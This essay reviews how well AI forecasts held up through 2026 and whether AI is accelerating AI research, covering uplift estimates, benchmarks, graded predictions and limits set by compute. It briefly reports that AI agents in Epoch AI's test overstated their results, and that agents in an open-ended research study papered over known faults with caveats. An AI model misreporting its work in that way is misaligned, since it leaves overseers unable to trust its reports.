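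If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the pace of research. Cotra (2026) estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The argument starts from effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, its growth rate is the sum of two others, c for training compute and s for better methods, so the pace of progress is c + s. If the pace doubles while c stays the same, methods have to improve at a rate of

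2(c + s) − c = c + 2s

which is 2 + c/s times the old rate. This comes to 3 if compute and methods used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress in methods is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute stays the same, researchers must then get four to nine times as much done for methods to improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so this multiple of researchers' output, the "uplift", has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps 10 today, with great uncertainty.

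The result depends heavily on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. In Demirer and colleagues' formula for software, even unlimited code raises output by only about a quarter. If extra labour were similarly limited in research, no amount of it could double or triple the rate at which methods improve. METR's estimate would then need another explanation, such as AI making each experiment more informative.

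### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees have reported increasingly large uplifts. In a forum thread, wunan quotes an earlier survey in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The average was 4 in April 2026, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12 with internal models in November.

These answers probably overstate the uplift. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and Anthropic's employees are judging their own company's product. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

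Respondents may also interpret the question differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic benefits as much from its AI as it would from having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as in programming. The article calls this very unlikely. An employee who finishes only a few programming tasks four times as fast could still honestly answer "four".

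Records of output don't rely on self-report, but they can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's productivity. The rise from 2 to 12 in the staff reports is probably better evidence than any single figure, because a constant bias would not produce a trend. But the reports come from different groups answering different questions, so even the trend is rough.

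### Tests of AI doing AI research

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method without help (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The method came from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Agents had to find their own way to achieve a similar improvement, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments.

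GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the two models would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The agents' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the method from their training. Epoch AI will need a new, unseen invention for each generation of models.

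*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, had used a broader test in July. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the work and rejected both results. A post about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, lists a lack of creativity and judgement among the agents' weaknesses.

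Both tests are small, covering one invention and two papers respectively. They also set a high standard, because published methods are the ideas that worked, and most human researchers would probably fail to match a particular one in a few days. Neither test measured how people would do under the same conditions, so neither shows that the agents were worse than a typical researcher.

### Faster research without independent researchers

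Agents can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent writing code and running experiments and 20 spent choosing ideas and interpreting results. If agents make the 80 hours of engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall. An agent working alone might still fail the project, because no researcher would be there to choose the right ideas and interpret the results correctly.

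METR likewise reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Agents are strongest where a program can measure the result. In an Anthropic test described by Tom's Hardware, a model has to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Many such improvements could add up to faster progress even if agents never invent a new method.

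The example is also in tension with Cotra's estimate. If judgement still takes 20 hours, the uplift can't exceed 5, however fast the engineering becomes. An uplift of 10 requires people to spend less than a tenth of the original total time on judgement. Agents may help with some of the judgement, for instance by suggesting ideas that a researcher can quickly reject. Faster engineering also lets researchers try ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try, as long as they have the compute to run the experiments.

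## How past forecasts compared with what happened

To be graded, a forecast needs a date, a measure and a probability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and said people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a miss, because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton gave a date but didn't specify how to measure "better". The headcount shows that AI had not replaced radiologists, but not whether a program could read scans better than they could, which is closer to what he predicted.

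Probabilities matter because unlikely things sometimes happen. Someone who gives each of ten events a 90% chance should expect one not to happen. For a quantity such as a test score, a forecaster can give a range that should contain the result 90% of the time.

A median forecast also differs from a most likely scenario. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. Forecasts of advanced AI often have this shape, because an unexpected obstacle could delay it by decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. As Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the scenario described the course of events they considered most likely. Their medians were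 later, so they thought events were more likely to run behind the scenario than ahead of it.

### Forecasts from 2016 to 2026

| Made | Forecaster | Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | When will deep learning outperform radiologists? | Within five years | 17% more US radiologists in 2023 than in 2014 |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | How fast will effective compute grow? | 3.6-fold a year | About 10.7-fold a year |
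| August 2021 | Paid forecasters | Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, in June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | Yes, in July 2025 |
| December 2024 | 421 volunteers | Best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| December 2024 | The same volunteers | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
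| December 2024 | More than 1,000 AI researchers | When will AI solve a famous open mathematical problem? | About 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |
| April 2025 | Authors of *AI 2027* | How fast will AI advance? | The scenario's pace | 70% to 90% of that pace |
| August 2025 | Benjamin Todd | Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
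| January 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | Top of the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026 | 169 | 174 in November 2026 |

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimated when "transformative" AI would arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defines this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She used several comparisons with biology to guess how much training compute such a system would need. One comparison used 10⁴⁵ operations, an estimate of all the computation animal brains performed during evolution. She then projected when effective compute would reach those amounts.

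Cotra's median forecast was around 2050. It is too early to check that date, but Scott Alexander examined the forecast's inputs in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computing. Her large error was assuming that better methods would increase what a given amount of compute could do by only about 30% a year. Epoch AI later put the figure at 200%.

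Differences in yearly growth compound, so changing this one input can move a forecast by a decade. If a system needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches that amount in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about 12. This calculation is simpler than Cotra's model.

Cotra relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly on a task that no system could yet do. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The 200% estimate is also uncertain.

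### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests for each June from 2022 to 2025. They made their forecasts on the platform Hypermind, with prizes for accuracy. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, one of the four tests, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025.

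A Google model reached 50.3% on MATH in 2022, on the day the first forecasts came due. The forecasters had expected 57.1% on MMLU, where the best score was 68%. Steinhardt (2022) notes in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Models improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at resisting deliberately altered images.

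Hypermind limited how wide a distribution the forecasters could enter, which explains some of the error. Steinhardt also bought a separate forecast for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI. Its members could enter any distribution they liked, so the limit doesn't explain their error. They had put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, four years after a model reached that score.

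A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a better explanation, that researchers had tried only a few methods on MATH. The early score was therefore weak evidence of what models could soon do, and the forecasters should have allowed for a wider range of results. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper.

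Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both well within the range he expected. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he ranks himself about level with the forecasting site Metaculus and ahead of the other groups, though he concedes that two questions are a small sample.

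### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* also dates from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It told the story of each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades its first three years:

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

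The evaluator judged the overall pace accurate and was most impressed by details such as the size of the largest training run in 2024, which Kokotajlo predicted would be about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Kokotajlo predicted some events too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

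In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Clara Collier goes through the essay with its author and calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate". They are a strong record for one person, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers are more likely to remember and grade an essay that proved accurate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

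In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others superforecasters, generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

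| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

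Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that changed slowly.

### Researchers, volunteers and the LEAP panel

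The organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. For its first survey, in 2016, Katja Grace emailed leading scientists to ask when AI would manage tasks such as folding laundry and writing school essays, and 352 replied. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander jokingly credits the surveyed experts with being the only people who predicted the AI revolution.

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Their median forecast for when AI would solve problems like the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar rewards, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026. He had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the breakthroughs. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July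 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters did much better on a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results with the median forecasts of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and unusually confident in fast progress. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, they predicted 62% and the actual score was 82%. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, possibly because some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

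The volunteers' largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey gave them a revenue figure that was partly months out of date, but their forecasts would probably still have been much too low with a current one. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he expected models to reach only 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. They reached 53% a year before that date. Most participants expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026,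 and by July they had $100 billion.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Extrapolating the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she adjusted upwards in case progress was speeding up.

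Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast now looked much too low, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, but reports from November that new models could finish a working week's work support her revision. The Epoch index also reached 169, her forecast for December, by September.

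Cotra had also made ten predictions about particular tasks, giving five about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she concludes that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Models had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. But they were far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether they could organise a child's birthday party. Two AI models helped with the scoring. One at first counted the prediction about a four-minute film with a plot as achieved, but the best examples it could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

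### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how long advances took with how long their scenario, *AI 2027*, had allowed. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace, at which an advance the scenario placed a year away takes about 18 months. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall figure to 70% to 90%.

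The scenario overestimated some measures and underestimated others. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. One author later told Second Thoughts that valuation had gone from 44% of the predicted speed to roughly on schedule within a few months, so a single grading can quickly become outdated.

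The overall figure also depends on choices Lifland and Kokotajlo made. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by subject, would have raised the February result from about 65% to 75%. The graph they originally published contained an error, and METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace it showed but 104% of the pace in their actual model. They also had to estimate how much AI was speeding up programmers, which nobody had measured well. They published their full list of predictions and preferred the less flattering average, so deliberate bias is unlikely, but an independent grader could reasonably get a different number.

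### Predictions that were too fast

Company leaders' predictions for specific dates have often failed. AI Forecast Ledger lists three for 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. Musk was plainly wrong. Amodei was far off if he meant all code, since Claude Code wrote only about 4% of the changes on GitHub in early 2026. Altman's prediction is more debatable, because companies were already paying for coding agents. By September 2025, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

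Of the five settled forecasts in the ledger, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025 came true. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing claims, so this one-in-five rate isn't a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts succeed.

Less famous forecasters made similar errors. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, when a leading model actually scored 37.2%. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* calls this his clearest miss because the best figure was $60 billion. A commenter replied that it was not yet April and that being off by less than a factor of two was hardly bad.

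Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on total economic output or employment by 2026, and they were right. They deserve credit because many of them also correctly expected models to improve quickly, yet did not assume the economy would change as fast. But a forecast of little change can be right every year until a large change arrives, so its success is only weak evidence about when one will come.

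### Which groups did best

Todd's comparison covers the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd says that what the leaders promised within six months generally took six to 18 months. This is consistent with the ledger's list of failures, because a prediction that comes true six months late still missed its stated date.

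Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress in percentage points added. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, adding the same number of points again gives a forecast of 6%, while continued doubling gives 8% and then 16%. Assuming continued doubling usually works better at low scores, although no score can keep doubling as it approaches 100%.

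### What the record proves

The record leaves little doubt that most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Their errors are weaker evidence of a general bias, because they are not independent. If the four events in the 2022 tournament were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same improvements in language models raised all four results, so a forecaster who didn't anticipate those improvements would be wrong about all four for the same reason.

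The choice of questions also affects the result. Organisers need outcomes they can check, and AI has improved fastest at tasks with checkable answers. Cotra makes this point about her own list, which she chose partly because the tasks were easy to specify. Questions about weddings, office politics or profits from AI might have made the same forecasters look too optimistic.

Forecasters who underestimated progress have partly corrected. Steinhardt's second forecasts were good, and the volunteers of December 2024 came close on most benchmarks. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark, but a year later her forecasts were too low. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra writes that one reason forecasters correct too slowly is that a large revision makes people doubt their earlier judgement. She had nevertheless raised her probability of transformative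 AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% in two years.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had also shaped Cotra's original estimate, and that she would have adjusted other inputs if the answer had come out much earlier. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study then available, which left her little room to choose. The reader answered that her later revisions showed several other ways to reach an earlier date. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but they could find the input that was wrong because Cotra had published her reasoning.

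Forecasters can also overcorrect. Todd says his forecasts improved after he recognised his two mistakes at the end of 2025. The one he now thinks may be too high is his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

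## Whether past pace supports forecasts of future progress

The simplest way to forecast AI is to extend a line on a chart. METR's time horizon has kept doubling since 2019, so anyone can calculate when it would reach a given length. To conclude that an important milestone will arrive on that date, a forecaster needs four premises:

1. The measure tracks abilities that matter outside the test.
2. It has grown regularly.
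3. The causes of the growth will persist.
4. A known level on the measure corresponds to the milestone.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so reaching a one-month horizon would take 3.8 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, models would get there in 498 days, in June 2027. At the 196-day doubling time measured since 2019, it would take 745 days, until February 2028.

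The starting point is uncertain too, so the table also starts from both ends of METR's confidence interval and from the model's 80% horizon.

| Horizon in February 2026 | A working month at 131 days per doubling | At 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (50% success) | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 5 hours (low end of the interval) | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 61 hours (high end) | August 2026 | November 2026 |
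| 70 minutes (80% success) | August 2028 | December 2029 |

If the time horizons for 80% and 50% success grow equally fast, models will reach a given task length at 80% success more than a year after they reach it at 50%. The reports from November 2026 that new models can finish tasks about a working week long are consistent with either doubling time, since a 12-hour horizon would grow to 33 hours by then on the slower trend and 54 hours on the faster one.

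### Checkable tasks and other work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks that a program can score, which include most of METR's, and performance on open-ended tasks. If this is right, a one-month horizon will mean a month of well-specified work, and it will provide little evidence about a month of a manager's or a scientist's normal work.

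Their main evidence is the July study in which agents failed to answer the questions of two unpublished papers. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed directions that impressed expert reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own automated reviews found the faults that experts later raised, they mostly added caveats to the text. They also finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

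A better harness could presumably fix the agents' failure to use their budget, but it is less clear what would make an agent abandon a bad idea. The study's researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early ideas.

One reply is that weaker abilities may lag behind coding but still improve. Horizons for tasks that involve reading a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for coding. If they also double every 131 days, they are about two to two and a half years behind. We can't estimate the lag for judgement this way, because nobody has a comparable series from which to calculate its growth rate. Lifland and colleagues mention preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, but these tests also used tasks with checkable answers.

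Practice may also be harder to get outside software. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss self-driving cars, which had to drive in real traffic before their makers could learn how they failed. Such data takes time to collect, and people may not want to be test subjects. A company can run a million programming exercises overnight, but not a million year-long negotiations. So the record supports extrapolating progress in programming and mathematics much better than in intellectual work as a whole.

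### Regular growth and new ideas

Since 2018, progress in language models has depended on a series of separate inventions: pretraining, prompting very large models, training on human preferences, reasoning before answering, and training agents to use tools. A smooth curve of progress can hide this. The curve might have flattened if one of these inventions had not appeared, and its past shape does not guarantee that another will.

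Andrej Karpathy made a version of this objection in an October 2025 interview that Understanding AI describes. Reinforcement learning scores thousands of tokens of reasoning by whether the final answer was right, which he compared to "sucking supervision through a straw". He expected a major change in method to fix this, and thought AI would then need "three or four or five more" such changes. He called the coming period the decade of agents rather than the year of agents.

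The usual reply is that new ideas have arrived steadily, so the trend already includes the time spent waiting for them. Five ideas in eight years is about one every 19 months. At that rate, the four to six changes Karpathy wants would take six to ten years, which is consistent with his estimate of a decade. If ideas arrive at random at the same average rate, the chance of none in the next two years is e^(−1.25), or 29%. These figures are rough, because another historian might count three ideas or ten.

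Progress can also continue between new ideas, because an old one can keep producing gains as training runs grow, as the Transformer did. Coding agents became dependable a month after Karpathy spoke, and Simon Willison credits this largely to more of the reinforcement learning that Karpathy had criticised. This doesn't refute Karpathy, who was talking about human-level intelligence, but it shows that a flawed method can achieve more than an expert expects.

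### Chips, electricity, memory and money

Growth in computing power is easier to examine than the supply of ideas, and parts of it have slowed. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips.

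The largest training runs, meanwhile, have grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continue, the largest run's share of newly sold computing power will double every year. If that share were 3% one year, it would be 96% five years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI chips serve other purposes, so there is some room for this share to grow for now. Once the leading companies have taken a much larger share, they can keep expanding their training runs at this pace only if the world builds chips faster. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks such an acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

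Individual companies' budgets raise the same problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Two more years of fourfold growth would raise Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to $640 billion.

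Electricity use is growing even more slowly. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will double their use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). It expects delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment to limit growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that the AI chips sold so far would draw over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 90 terawatt-hours a year. Adding AI's share of the projected increase, about 375 terawatt-hours, would multiply that by about five. Five years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply computing power by nearly 100. Chips would have to become about 20 times as efficient to make up the difference, unless the agency's projection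 is too low.

Memory is scarce too. AI orders and long-term supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, as cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

However, raw computing power understates what the chips can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even so, demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*), so companies must choose between serving customers and running experiments.

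A slowdown in computing would probably delay milestones without stopping progress. Suppose training compute has grown fivefold a year and better methods have added a factor of three, so effective compute has grown 15-fold a year. If growth in training compute falls to 2.5-fold, effective compute still grows 7.5-fold, which is 74% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. A 131-day doubling time would then lengthen to 176 days, and a time horizon of one working month would arrive in December 2027 instead of June. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, but their forecasts are early because they expect AI to take over the research.

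### What level counts as a milestone

Nobody knows what an AI with a one-month time horizon on METR's scale would allow a company to do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used to extrapolate time horizons to forecast a milestone it calls Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

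In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 131 days per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone forward by seven months. By August the group considered it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* had raised a related doubt in 2025, that even if models could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, fully automating AI research would probably take longer.

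Forecasters can respond by choosing a measure with a clearer finishing line. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project switched mainly to uplift in programming. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Its simplest model takes three inputs, for which Kokotajlo chose these values:

- AI now makes a company's programmers 2 times as fast.
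- Uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months.
- An Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20.

Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months and end in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
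| Doubling every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

A forecast based on productivity uplift depends less on the chosen endpoint than on the starting value, which is an advantage over one based on time horizons. But the data for the starting value are poor. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lower figure from METR's second productivity trial, as roughly the minimum, while Anthropic's staff reported 4 in April. The same staff surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would be a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because one unusually strong model came out during the period, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

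The full model adds forecasts based on revenue and time horizons. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found reassuring. He had chosen the inputs for all of them, though, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced its choices. The three forecasters also interpreted the same evidence very differently:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% | 90% |
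|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland put his dates later than the model's because the model might contain unknown mistakes and doesn't include a shortage of training data as a separate obstacle.

### The November forecasts

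Three months later the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

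Their biggest reason was the estimate by METR that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They tried several ways of projecting this forward:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
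| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use information about one company. The February date also relies on only the model runs that match the acceleration the group infers from METR's report. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the fastest of the three, an acceleration that large had less than a 4% chance in the full model. Keeping only those runs assumes that the model is sound and that something unlikely happened. The model may instead be wrong, in which case those runs are a poor guide to what comes next. The group acknowledges that it has no firm explanation for the error.

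### Cotra's calculation and the replies to it

Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold uplift for Anthropic's researchers also starts from METR's report. It assumes that compute for experiments has stayed on its old trend, and therefore attributes all of the faster improvement in methods to extra research labour.

Cotra compares such an uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinks no amount of hiring could have achieved it. She then supposes that the process compounds, with faster researchers building better AI, which makes them faster again. She writes that the trend, taken naively, leads to superintelligence within a year.

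Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind about what they imply. He objects that Anthropic has probably raised compute for experiments above its old trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. If compute for experiments is twice what the old trend would have given, Cotra's formula requires 2 to 4.5 times the labour instead of 4 to 9 times.

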